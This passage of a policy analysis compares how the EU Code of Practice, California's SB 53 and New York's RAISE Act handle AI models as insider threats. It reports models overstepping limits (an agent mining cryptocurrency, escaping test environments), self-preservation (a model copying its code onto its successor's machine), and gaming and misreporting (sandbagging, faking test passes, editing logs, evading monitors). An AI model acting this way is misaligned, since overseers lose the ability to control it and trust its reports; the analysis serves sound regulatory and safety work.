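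A developer could use this to argue that its model misbehaved without being hostile. The argument is weak for self-exfiltration, which the definition lists by name, but more plausible for other conduct. For example, *AI models broke out of a testing environment* (2026), by the law firm Allens, recounts a case that Alibaba researchers reported in March 2026. During training, an experimental agent called ROME diverted its allocated processors to mine cryptocurrency, which nobody had asked it to do. A company would treat an employee who did this as an insider threat. Under the Code, somebody would first have to decide whether ROME was hostile or had merely found a strange way to earn its training reward.

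Pistillo and colleagues would avoid that question. They argue that a model with privileged access poses a risk "functionally indistinguishable" from that of a human insider, because the damage is the same either way. They also caution that models that misbehave in adversarial experiments may not do so in deployment.

### What changes when the insider is a model

Personnel security relies on facts about people that don't hold for models. An employer can check an employee's past, and an employee who causes harm risks losing their career and freedom. According to Martin and Mercer, most known human insiders turned harmful after they joined, rather than joining as deliberate infiltrators. So it makes sense for employers to watch for changes in staff they once had good reason to trust.

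A model may acquire a harmful tendency in training, in which case every copy has it when first deployed. Suppose a company requires two people to approve each change to its servers, and one employee in a thousand would knowingly approve sabotage. If the two approvers are independent, the chance that both would do so is one in a million. If the approvers are two copies of the same model, and there is a one in a thousand chance that this model would approve sabotage, the second approval adds almost no protection, and the chance stays close to one in a thousand.

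Self-exfiltration has no close human parallel, because the model takes its own weights. A security team that guards the weights against people also has to consider that the software legitimately running on them could send them out.

Under Measure 6.1, developers must set a "Security Goal" that names the threat actors their security should withstand. These must include insider threats, which by definition include hostile models. The glossary describes outside attackers who don't work for a state fairly precisely, as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and major attack infrastructure of their own, but no existing access to the company. There is no equivalent description for insiders. The measure only requires developers to consider the current and expected capabilities of their models. The drafters may have been thinking that more capable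 models attract more capable thieves, but the requirement also suits a model that is itself the attacker, since the required protection would then rise with the attacker's abilities.

### Which safeguards would hold a hostile model

Appendix 4.4 has four objectives and lists one measure for each.

| Objective | Listed measure | Effect on a hostile model |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the weights from insiders who seek work-related access | Background checks on employees and contractors who have or might get access to unreleased weights | None directly; may keep out a human accomplice |
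| Raise awareness of insider threats | Training in recognising and reporting them | Helps only if the model leaves signs that people notice |
| Reduce the risk of self-exfiltration | Sandboxes, such as virtual machines and isolated code execution | Restrains the model for as long as the sandbox holds |
| Reduce the risk of sabotage to model training and use | Checks of training data for signs of tampering | Catches sabotage only if it passes through the training data |

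The background checks and staff training come from ordinary personnel security. Training could still help if it teaches engineers to recognize a misbehaving agent, such as one that requests passwords it doesn't need. But the Code doesn't require the training to cover models, and even if it did, a person would still have to notice the misbehavior.

A sandbox is a closed computing environment that limits which files and networks a program can reach. Of the listed measures, it best fits the premise that the model can't be trusted, because a blocked network port stops a model whether it is hostile or just makes a mistake. But models need access to be useful. A coding agent that can't read the company's code or install software isn't much help, and each permission it gets is a possible way out of the sandbox. Allens describes how models broke out of a testing environment in July 2026.

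The measure against sabotage is the least convincing of the four, because tampering with training data is mostly something people do to models. *AI Integrity*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted malicious text in public code repositories in 2025. DeepSeek R1 trained on that text, and users could then bypass its safety restrictions. Checking the training data is a sensible defence against such an attack, and it would also help if a hostile model wrote poisoned training examples for its successor.

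But a model with access to a company's code could do damage in many other ways. CISA's description of sabotage includes deleting code to prevent normal operations and failing to follow IT procedures. A model could also introduce a bug into a safety test so that the test always reports a pass, and checking the training data would not reveal the bug.

Several measures outside Appendix 4.4 would also restrain a hostile model, although they appear to be aimed at thieves. Appendix 4.2 requires developers to keep a registry of every device and location that stores the weights, encrypt the stored weights, and raise an alert when anyone copies them to an unmanaged device. Appendix 4.3 requires developers to authorise access only for the software and people that need it, and suggests limiting the rate at which data can leave.

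A rate limit can give the security team plenty of time to notice a model's weights being copied out, whatever the model intends. In a hypothetical case where the weights take up 2 terabytes and the limit is 1 megabyte per second, copying them would take about 23 days, even if the model used the whole allowance. At 100 kilobytes per second, it would take about 230 days. A rate limit gives less protection against sabotage, which can require very little data. A change that disables a safety check may take a hundred bytes, which would pass either limit in about a thousandth of a second or less.

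The Code does give the AI Office a way to ask for more. Measure 6.2 requires developers to implement whatever is appropriate to meet their Security Goal, "including" the measures in Appendix 4, so that list is a minimum. A developer may replace a listed measure only with one that achieves the same objective, and it must explain in its report to the AI Office how its protections meet the goal. A developer that does nothing against sabotage except check its training data has therefore completed the list but arguably hasn't met the goal, because the goal has to cover hostile models. This is a firmer basis for a demand than the Code's wording on "adversarial pressure".

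The security duties also start earlier than the full tests for deception. They fall under Commitment 6, which applies throughout the model's lifecycle, until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them. Appendices 4.2 and 4.3 deal specifically with unreleased weights. However, developers may phase in the protections as a model's capabilities grow, so a model that hides its abilities might also delay them.

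### Testing staff but not models

Appendix 4.5 covers assurance, meaning evidence that the protections work. Most of its measures are general, such as outside security reviews, rewards for finding software flaws, intrusion detection and a team that responds to alerts. The only measure specific to insiders is periodic integrity testing of personnel, listed under the objective "validation of insider threat security mitigations".

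The Code doesn't explain what such a test involves. An employer might have an apparent stranger offer a researcher money for a confidential file, then see whether the researcher reports the offer. A similar test for a model could involve leaving a fake administrator password where the model will find it. The appendix lists no equivalent test for models, but Pistillo and colleagues recommend adversarial tests of this kind for models in government, in settings that match the models' actual work.

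A model might recognise the trap and behave well for that reason. The developer can reduce this problem by testing the sandbox instead of the model's character, for example by telling the model to escape and seeing whether it can. If 200 independent attempts that resemble real use all fail, the developer can be about 95% confident that the true success rate is below 1.5%. The model could still deliberately underperform, so human specialists should also try to escape, starting with the access the model would have. A sandbox that withstands both gives the developer much better grounds for confidence than a record of good behaviour.

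Developers may already have to test containment in some form. The objective calls for validation of insider protections without limiting it to people. The sandbox is one of those protections, so a developer that tests only its staff hasn't validated it. The appendix also calls for frequent red-teaming (simulated attacks) of network access "as appropriate", and a red team could easily start inside the sandbox. A developer could reply that it carried out the listed measure as written. The wording of the objective favours the AI Office, but the drafters could have avoided the dispute by adding a sentence about testing containment.

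Even without such a test, Pistillo and colleagues recommend both continuous monitoring that tries to block misaligned actions promptly and further controls to prevent harm from models that get past testing and monitoring. The Code's intrusion detection could catch a model that scans the network or opens unusual connections, but it may well miss one that does damage through files it is allowed to edit.

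### The exemption for weaker models

The stated purpose of Commitment 6 is to keep the risks from "unauthorised releases, unauthorised access, and/or model theft" acceptable. The list omits sabotage, although Appendix 4.4 requires protection against it. This mismatch matters because developers don't have to apply Commitment 6 to a model whose capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download.

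Suppose a company's model, Alder, is somewhat weaker than a free model called Birch. A criminal group succeeds in 30 of every 100 attempted break-ins with Birch and would succeed in 25 with Alder. Stealing Alder would take the group a lot of effort and give it a worse tool than the one it already has. Strictly protecting Alder's weights would cost the company money and make hardly anyone safer. The exemption is reasonable here, and it spares developers behind the frontier a considerable expense.

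Suppose the company uses Alder internally to maintain the software that logs Alder's own actions. Alder submits one harmful change to that software each week, and human reviewers catch 98% of such changes. Over a year, the chance that at least one gets through is about 65%. Birch does not affect this figure because it has no access to the company's systems. The harm Alder can do as an insider depends on its permissions and on how well the company checks its work, but the exemption depends only on how Alder compares with a model outside the company.

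The exemption removes the whole commitment, including the sandbox, the data checks and the assurance measures. The company still has to assess Alder for loss of control and take appropriate safety measures, but the part of the Code that mentions sabotage by models no longer applies to Alder.

The gap is partly closed if Alder attacks a stronger model, because Commitment 6 requires the company to protect that model from insiders, including AI models of every kind. If Alder tampers with the stronger model's training data, the company must still check that data, even though Alder is exempt. The gap is widest when a weak model attacks something other than a protected model, such as a customer's software or its own logs.

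A weaker model is presumably also less skilled at sabotage, which supports the exemption. But sabotage may not take much skill when the model already has permission to edit the files. The Code also doesn't specify how to compare two models when one is better at writing software and the other at biology. A narrower exemption could have waived only the measures against theft and kept the sandbox for any model that works with real access.

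By the same reasoning, the security duties end once a developer publishes a model's weights, because nobody needs to steal them anymore. The developer may keep using the model on its own servers, where the model could do as much damage as before.

### Reporting a model that copies itself out

If the protections fail, the incident rules in Commitment 9 apply. Under Measure 9.3, the deadline for the first report to the AI Office depends on the kind of harm. The developer must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including self-exfiltration, within five days of learning that its model was involved or suspecting so "with reasonable likelihood".

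| Harm | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including self-exfiltration | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

The Code thus allows half as much time to report that a model has copied itself out of its developer's systems as it does to report a death. The deadlines make sense if they reflect how quickly the authorities might need to act, because a copy on an unknown server could go on causing harm while people investigate.

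The glossary's definition of self-exfiltration helps with early detection because it covers a model's access to the weights in secure storage as well as their transfer. A model that reached its own weights but could not transfer them arguably meets the definition already. If the sandbox stopped the model before it reached the weights, the event would be a near miss, meaning a serious incident that could have happened but didn't. A near miss does not trigger the five-day report, though it can oblige the developer to update its risk report within a reasonable time. It seems a pity to treat near misses less urgently, since a failed attempt is some of the best evidence about a hostile model.

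Sabotage by a model has no deadline of its own, so the developer has to classify it by the harm it causes, for example as a cyberattack or serious damage to property. If a model quietly weakened a company's safety tests for six months without yet causing harm, the sabotage might not fit any row of the table.

The initial report covers the dates, the victims, the chain of events, the model's involvement and the response. Measure 9.2 also requires a root-cause analysis, which the developer can leave for a later report. The analysis must describe the outputs that led to the incident and the factors behind them, including the inputs and "any failures or circumventions" of the safeguards. The developer must send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

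This analysis works whether or not one assumes the model is adversarial. After a malfunction, an engineer might trace a deleted file to an unclear instruction and a missing backup. After a suspected escape, an investigator could use the same information to find out whether the model searched for a weakness in the sandbox or came across one by accident. The developer doesn't have to decide whether the model was hostile, which avoids the difficulty with the definition of insider threats.

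However, as with New York's reporting period, every deadline starts only when the developer knows, or at least suspects, that its model was involved. Measure 9.1 directs developers to look for incidents in sources such as police reports, news coverage and social media posts. These sources can reveal harm that people have already noticed, but a model that quietly copies itself out is more likely to leave its first traces in the company's own logs. If the model can also edit those logs, the five-day deadline may never start.

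A recital in the Code explains that relevant information "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a developer learns of an incident, so developers should record it in advance. They must keep the documentation for at least five years. Nothing in the recital suggests that the drafters were thinking of a model that overwrites the evidence, but logs that the model cannot alter would protect against that too.

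### Reasoning that people can no longer read

Measure 7.5 also requires developers to tell the AI Office about material changes that affect how they assess and reduce risk. One of its examples is a model whose chain of thought has become "less legible by humans". This could make a hostile model harder to catch, because a monitor that detects sabotage by reading the model's reasoning could miss attempts in the parts it can't read.

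The company would have to report such a change if it was material, but the measure does not require it to keep the reasoning readable. The measure also does not define "less legible", so a gradual decline over several models might never look material in any single report. The example does show, however, that a safeguard can weaken because the model has changed, even if the safeguard itself stays the same.

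Under Measure 7.1, developers report how they use the model, including its use in "the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". This matters because a company that uses one model to check another is trusting a checker that may be a copy of the model it checks. Copies may share the same faults or, in the worst case, conceal each other's misbehavior. Once the AI Office knows that a company uses one model to check another, it can ask how often the checker misses deliberate sabotage, but Measure 7.1 does not require the company to measure this.

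Under Measure 7.3, developers must also outline how they intend to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models. The AI Office could use this outline, together with the information on current use, to see where models have the access and opportunity to interfere with their successors.

A developer that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith may submit its full report up to 15 business days late, provided it sends an interim version without delay. The interim version must include the information on less legible reasoning, but the developer can leave the description of the model's work overseeing other models for the full report.

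## California's SB 53 on models that evade or deceive their developer

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, addresses models that deceive their developers. Developers can't opt out of it because it is a statute, whereas the EU Code's provisions on hostile models bind only the companies that sign the Code. The Act mostly regulates what companies publish and report, and only a few lines of it concern deceptive models.

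### Catastrophic risk

Most of the Act's duties depend on the term "catastrophic risk". It means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

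- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

In the weapons case, the model is a tool and the wrongdoer is a person. The crimes on the list don't necessarily involve a model that disobeys instructions, since a person could order a cyberattack and then let the model carry it out unsupervised. Only evasion of control describes a model acting against the people responsible for it. "Evading" also suggests that the model does something to escape control, rather than that the controls simply fail. But the legislature didn't define the word, so it might also cover a trading agent that keeps trading because of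 a bug in its stop command.

The thresholds exclude a model that evades control and destroys $900 million of property, and one that kills 40 people in each of three separate incidents. A fall in the developer's share price doesn't count as property damage. But the definition covers the development, storage and use of a model as well as its release, so a model that has never been released outside the company can pose a catastrophic risk.

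### The four kinds of critical safety incident

Frontier developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES), California's disaster-response agency. New York and Illinois define the term identically, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026).

| Incident | Harm required | Who acts, according to the wording |
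|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to, modification of or exfiltration of a model's weights | Death or bodily injury | Not specified |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | The model, perhaps on a person's behalf |
| Loss of control of a model | Death or bodily injury | Not specified |
| Deception of the developer that subverts its controls or monitoring | None | The model |

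Shortly before the final votes, amendments limited some kinds of incident to those that result in actual harm, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The enacted item on deception does not require actual harm.

It makes sense to treat deception differently because it is much easier to miss than a death caused by a model. The authorities will probably hear about a death with or without a reporting law. Arnold and Llerena similarly object that a law triggered only by massive harm gives governments little information they wouldn't already have. Deception also weakens the monitoring that the developer relies on to prevent harm. Reporting it could warn the state while there is still time to act.

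### What counts as deceiving the developer

The deception item covers a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring". This wording states distrust of a model about as directly as a statute could, but a developer has to report only if every part of the definition applies.

The Act doesn't define "deceptive techniques". If a coding agent's tests crash and it reports "all tests passed", that could be a lie or a mistake. Under the EU Code's definition, the developer could ask whether the agent systematically produces false beliefs, without considering its motives. California's wording leaves room to argue that a technique requires some purpose. Arnold and Llerena warn that deception is notoriously hard to define, especially if the definition depends on the AI agent's intent.

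The deception must also target the developer. A model that hides its actions from a hospital's monitoring software deceives a customer, which isn't enough unless the model also subverts the developer's own controls.

The item excludes deception in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes one such experiment, in which a model due to be replaced inserted its own code into the computer meant for its successor. Without the exclusion, a developer that ran a test like this a thousand times and caught 30 deceptions might have to file 30 reports with the state, which would give it a good reason to run fewer tests.

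This exclusion covers only evaluations designed to bring out the deception, although Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, describes reportable incidents as those that happen "outside of an evaluation". If a model falsifies its activity logs during a test of its hacking skills, the developer may still have to report it, because the test was designed to elicit hacking. Sandbagging in an ordinary capability test might count for the same reason. The developer would have to accept that such a test is one of its "controls", which seems fair if it uses the result to decide whether to release the model.

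Finally, the deception must occur in a manner that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". This presumably excludes trivial cases from reporting, such as an agent that conceals that it skipped a spelling check. But the Act doesn't specify a baseline or how large an increase is material. Suppose a developer estimates the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 100,000, then raises the estimate to 2 in 100,000 after catching its model disabling a monitor. The estimate has doubled but risen by only 0.001 percentage points. Two companies could disagree in good faith about whether that increase is material.

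A regulator could argue that evading the developer's control is one of the three kinds of conduct in the definition of catastrophic risk, so a model that has done it has shown part of what a catastrophe would require. The developer could answer that a catastrophe also requires mass harm, and that a model that disabled a monitor to finish its work sooner has shown no sign of causing any. The developer makes this judgement first, and if it decides the incident doesn't qualify, the state may never hear about it.

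### Internal use

The Act also treats the model as a possible opponent in its rules on internal use. Large developers must explain in their frontier AI frameworks how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, including risks from a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". They must also explain how they review risks and safeguards before deciding to use a model extensively inside the company.

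This wording is broader than the deception item because it also covers a model that circumvents oversight openly, for example by sending its work through a server that nobody monitors. The developer must plan for assessing and managing that risk before anything goes wrong. It can choose how to do so, but state law then requires it to follow its own published framework.

The legislature didn't define "internal use". Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025) suggests the term may refer to updates or modifications to a model. A more natural reading is that it covers employees and agents using the model for the company's work. It is less clear whether it covers a model that is only being tested, and a company could use that uncertainty to leave its newest model out of its assessments.

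Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule if they notify OES in writing, large developers must send OES a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. A company that carried out no assessment in a given quarter apparently has nothing to summarise. Arnold and Llerena point out that if an assessment triggers reporting but has no minimum content, companies have a reason to assess less. The framework duty limits this incentive, since a company that promised regular assessments would break the law by skipping them.

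These summaries are exempt from California's public records law, and OES must restrict access to staff with a specific need to know. An earlier version of the bill would have made the risk assessments public, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Industry groups objected even to the confidential version, arguing that reports every three months were unnecessary and that criminals or foreign adversaries might get hold of them. Some secrecy is sensible, because a description of how a model got past its monitor could help somebody else do the same. But secrecy also prevents outside researchers from checking whether developers took deception seriously in their assessments.

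### Where the Act relies on supervision

The Act uses "loss of control" without defining it. The legislature's findings list it as one example of the risks from "malicious uses and malfunctions". Those two categories fit the premise that a model is a supervised tool, but they don't clearly cover a model that works against its developer, which is neither being misused nor malfunctioning in the ordinary sense.

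Loss of control also counts as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Suppose a model copies itself to a rented server, makes no effort to hide this, and runs there for a month without hurting anyone. The developer has plainly lost control, but neither the weights item nor the loss-of-control item applies without an injury, and the deception item doesn't apply because the model hid nothing. The developer would not have to report this to California, but the EU Code would require a report within five days.

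The reporting period has a similar weakness. Developers have 15 days from "discovering" an incident to report it, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if they discover an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. A developer that finds a gap in its logs could argue that it hasn't discovered an incident until it knows why the gap is there. The EU Code's deadlines, by contrast, can start from a reasonable suspicion. Industry groups complained that 15 days may be too short to establish the facts, but the Act deals with this fairly well by letting developers amend their reports later.

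The initial report only has to give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use. The developer doesn't have to analyse how the model got past its controls.

The Act does not prescribe any safeguard. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the bill as "very light-touch" and said that developers simply have to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. Developers must describe their capability thresholds, but the Act has no counterpart to the EU Code's duty to minimise deception in tests. It also does not require developers to show that their monitoring would catch a model trying to evade it.

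Even SB 53's ban on misleading the public assumes that developers can learn the truth about their models. Developers may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but the ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. This exception would probably cover a company that declared its model harmless because the model had deliberately underperformed in testing. That is fair to the company, but it means nobody is responsible for a false statement made to the public.

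### Deception that nobody discovers

Under SB 53, developers can report a model's deception only if they eventually discover it, so the state learns mainly about attempts that were easier to detect.

Suppose models deceive their developers 100 times a year in ways that would qualify as incidents, and monitoring catches 90% of clumsy attempts and 5% of skilled ones. In the first year, 60 attempts are clumsy and 40 are skilled, so developers discover 56. A year later the models are more capable. Now 20 attempts are clumsy and 80 are skilled, so developers discover 22. Reports have fallen by more than half, and an official reading them could easily conclude that the problem was going away, even though models deceived their developers just as often.

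Every developer can still learn what to look for from a single well-documented case, and a rising number of reports would be alarming in itself. But a low number is weak evidence of safety unless one also knows how good the monitoring is.

A law could require that information. For example, a developer might plant 200 simulated sabotage attempts in its own systems and find that its monitor catches 120 of them, or 60%. If the same monitor caught 12 real attempts over the year, the true number would be about 20. This estimate assumes that real attempts are about as hard to spot as planted ones, which is doubtful for a skilled model, but it is much better than a count of caught attempts alone. SB 53 doesn't require developers to measure their monitors this way.

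The Act also lets members of the public report incidents to OES, and it protects employees who manage these risks if they tell the Attorney General about a violation or a specific and substantial danger. Whistleblowers are most useful when a company knows about an incident and does not report it, but if the model has deceived the company, its employees may have nothing to disclose.

Outside victims are a better check in that case, because they can see effects that the developer has missed. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed a break-in on 16 July 2026, five days before OpenAI revealed that its own models were responsible. But outsiders won't notice deception whose effects stay inside the company, such as a model quietly sabotaging its developer's safety research.

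### From the vetoed SB 1047 to the final wording

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had proposed a much stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. According to the committee's summary, SB 1047 would have imposed many duties on developers starting before training, including cybersecurity safeguards and the ability to shut the whole system down. Developers would have had to hire outside auditors, and they could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

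Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that the bill targeted only the largest models, ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, and was not based on empirical analysis. According to Mission Local, eight members of Congress from California had urged him to veto it, calling the concerns behind the bill "hypothetical".

Unlike SB 53, the vetoed SB 1047 would have imposed safeguards. But its shutdown switch, like the stop button in the EU AI Act, mainly suits a supervised tool, so SB 1047 was stronger than SB 53 but not necessarily better suited to deceptive models. Its mandatory audits might have helped more, depending on what the auditors tested.

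A closer match for the language on circumventing oversight appears in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom commissioned around the time of the veto and his working group published in June 2025. In a passage that the Assembly committee quoted, the working group warned that capable systems may develop deceptive behaviours, "including circumventing oversight mechanisms", and that internal testing therefore needs oversight too. SB 53's rule on internal use repeats that quoted phrase. The report also documented "strategic deception" and "alignment scheming" by AI systems, according to Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*.

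Legislators voting on SB 53 had evidence that models could evade oversight and deceive people. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection first classed loss of control under malfunctions, then went "beyond malfunctions" to describe models that evade oversight. One example was GPT-4, which told a hired worker that it was a visually impaired human to get the worker to solve a puzzle meant to keep bots out. The committee noted that such behaviour had appeared in research settings and that experts disagree considerably about the danger. SB 53's wording on deception was therefore probably deliberate.

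The Act also places less emphasis on outside verification than the working group's report. The group described its approach as "trust but verify" and named three key instruments of transparency: whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information-sharing. The Act's findings repeat that sentence almost exactly but omit third-party evaluations. Another finding repeats the group's claim that transparency can advance accountability, competition and public trust, but drops the words "as part of a trust-but-verify approach". Late amendments also removed the independent audits that an earlier version of SB 53 would have required from 2030. Large developers still have to describe how they use third parties, but the Act sets no minimum.

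### The dispute over verification

Critics of SB 53 say it relies on companies' own accounts, with little verification. Companies describe their own safeguards, assess their own models and report their own failures. The Office of Emergency Services must review the incident reports it receives from developers, but the Act gives it no power to inspect a model or demand its logs. Arnold and Llerena want authorities to have the power to investigate and to specify what reports contain.

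The most detailed defence is Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report with thirteen authors. Its argument starts from a dilemma: if lawmakers act too early, they may entrench policies that don't work, and if they wait, they may leave people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 offers a way out by producing evidence. Companies have most of the expertise, so they design the safeguards and disclose how well these work, and the state uses what it learns to write better rules. (The lead writer, Scott Singer, was also a lead writer of the working group's report, so he is defending an approach he helped to design.)

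In a letter to the legislature supporting the bill, Anthropic argued that disclosure was preferable to the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. It also warned that without legal duties, competition could push companies to cut back their safety work and disclose less.

This is a strong argument against writing particular safeguards into law. In 2025 nobody could have said with confidence which monitoring system would work against a deceptive model, and a mandated shutdown switch could have given false comfort. The argument is much weaker against requiring proof, because the legislature could have let each company choose its safeguards and still required it to show that they work when a model tries to get around them.

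The defence also depends on the evidence reaching the state, and a deceptive model undermines this step most. Ziosi concedes part of this. The Carnegie report says California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluations and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and that SB 53 should not be the last word.

Mondaq's article on the working group's report questions whether anyone can verify the safety of systems that deceive, even with transparency and outside evaluators. That seems too pessimistic, since evaluators can test a sandbox or a monitor without knowing what a model intends. But in the Californian debate, "verify" usually means checking that a company followed its procedures, which is much easier than checking that the procedures would catch a deceptive model.

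### The reporting system in 2026

SB 53's first year produced little public evidence about how well the reporting works. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a secure portal for incident reports and internal-use summaries, but it gives no count of either. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce annual reports with anonymised, aggregated information about incidents. Until then, outsiders can't tell how many incidents, if any, developers have reported.

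The best-known test of the Act's reporting rule was the attack on Hugging Face. At an Assembly hearing on 10 August, an OES official testified that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. OES later told the newspaper that the Act was never meant to require reports of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack. Attorney General Rob Bonta has since announced an investigation into the attack.

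The published documents have been easier to check. In February, the Midas Project, a watchdog that had supported the bill, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed this, and the Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, according to Fortune (2026). *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the group claimed in September that OpenAI had again failed to publish risk assessments it had promised, including for loss of control.

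No court has ruled on these allegations. They give the Act's defenders some support, because an outside group was able to compare a company's public promises with its publications. Nobody outside OES can make that comparison for the confidential summaries on internal use, where a deceptive model would probably first cause trouble. The maximum penalty is also modest, at $1 million per violation, which the late amendments cut from $10 million, and it applies only to large developers.

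OpenAI asked for stricter rules in August. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wants SB 53 to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach a third party's security. It also wants stronger protections to stop models from "circumventing internal security controls". This would require developers to have a safeguard, which the Act currently does not. As Engadget describes it, the proposal wouldn't require them to prove that the monitoring works on a model trying to avoid it.

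Newsom's office told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated", but its built-in review is limited to definitions that determine who the Act covers. Each year the Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The review doesn't include the definition of a critical safety incident, so the legislature would have to reconsider the harm requirements and the deception item on its own initiative.

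### The auditor laws of September 2026

On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that neither law requires companies to have an audit. Under AB 1405, from 2029, auditors must register with the state before they audit the controls that AI companies need to comply with state law. They may not audit their own earlier work or have interests that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, and they must keep their reports for at least ten years. The state will also offer a voluntary credential for "independent verification organizations". Companies still have some incentive to hire an auditor, because an audit can help reduce their legal liability for harm.

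Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said that the industry shouldn't "grade its own homework", as quoted in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. She is concerned about the developer's honesty, and registered auditors should help with that. Whether they also help with a dishonest model depends on what the company commits to in its framework, since an audit of compliance with SB 53 will mostly check whether the company followed that framework. If the company commits to a monitor that catches 95% of planted sabotage attempts, the auditor can ask for the test results. But if it commits only to "appropriate monitoring", it can pass the audit with a monitor it has never tested against a deceptive model.

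Newsom went further nine days later with Executive Order N-9-26, which brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year and convened experts to recommend stronger safety laws. According to Mondaq, the order also raises the possibility of placing verification organisations inside frontier AI companies and of requiring a government-verified "kill switch". People on site could examine logs and internal tests that never appear in a quarterly summary. How useful the kill switch is would depend on how the government verifies it. Checking that it stops an idle model is a test suited to a supervised tool. A stricter verifier would also try it on a model instructed to keep itself running.

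## New York's RAISE Act before and after its amendment, and Illinois's SB 315

New York's legislature has passed two quite different versions of the RAISE Act. It passed the first in June 2025, three months before California enacted SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after lawmakers agreed to amend it. The amendment, which she signed in March 2026, repealed the original provisions and replaced most of them with California's.

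### The June 2025 bill

AGORA, a database of AI laws, reproduces the original in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025). Large developers had to report "safety incidents", which included any known case of critical harm and four other kinds of event:

- a frontier model autonomously doing something other than at a user's request;
- theft, malicious use, accidental release or "escape" of a model's weights, or unauthorised access to them;
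- a critical failure of any technical or administrative controls;
- unauthorised use of a model.

Each of the four had to provide "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm, but none required an actual injury. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused either by a weapon of mass destruction or by a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

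The first item applied whatever the reason for the model's behaviour. If the bill had covered ROME, the Alibaba agent that mined cryptocurrency during training, its developer would not have needed to decide whether ROME was hostile. The drawback is that agents often do things nobody requested. If an agent takes one unrequested step in every 10,000 tasks, a company running 5 million tasks a day would have 500 such events. The condition about increased risk would have had to screen out nearly all of them, and the bill didn't explain how to apply it.

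The bill also required developers to put appropriate safeguards in place before deploying a model, and prohibited deployment if it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A developer's safety protocol had to describe tests of whether the model could "evade the control" of its developer or user. The developer also had to keep test records detailed enough for third parties to repeat the procedure.

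"Deploy" included using a model as well as supplying it to others, with exceptions for training, development and evaluation, so a company that let an unreleased model run its payroll was deploying it. It was less clear whether a company was deploying a model that wrote code for its successor, because the exception covered developing "the frontier model", which may mean only the model in use.

Still, the bill relied on test results being accurate. If a model had hidden its abilities during testing, the risk would have looked reasonable and the ban would not have applied.

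The drafters may not have had hostile models in mind. IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk* reports that Assemblymember Alex Bores, who sponsored the bill, expressed distrust of developers, complaining that AI companies' behaviour "didn't add up to" their voluntary commitments.

### What the amendment changed

Hochul objected that the bill lacked "adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She praised the agreed version for creating a "unified benchmark" with California in the signing statement, published in EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*. In the same statement, Bores said the agreed version went beyond SB 53 in significant ways.

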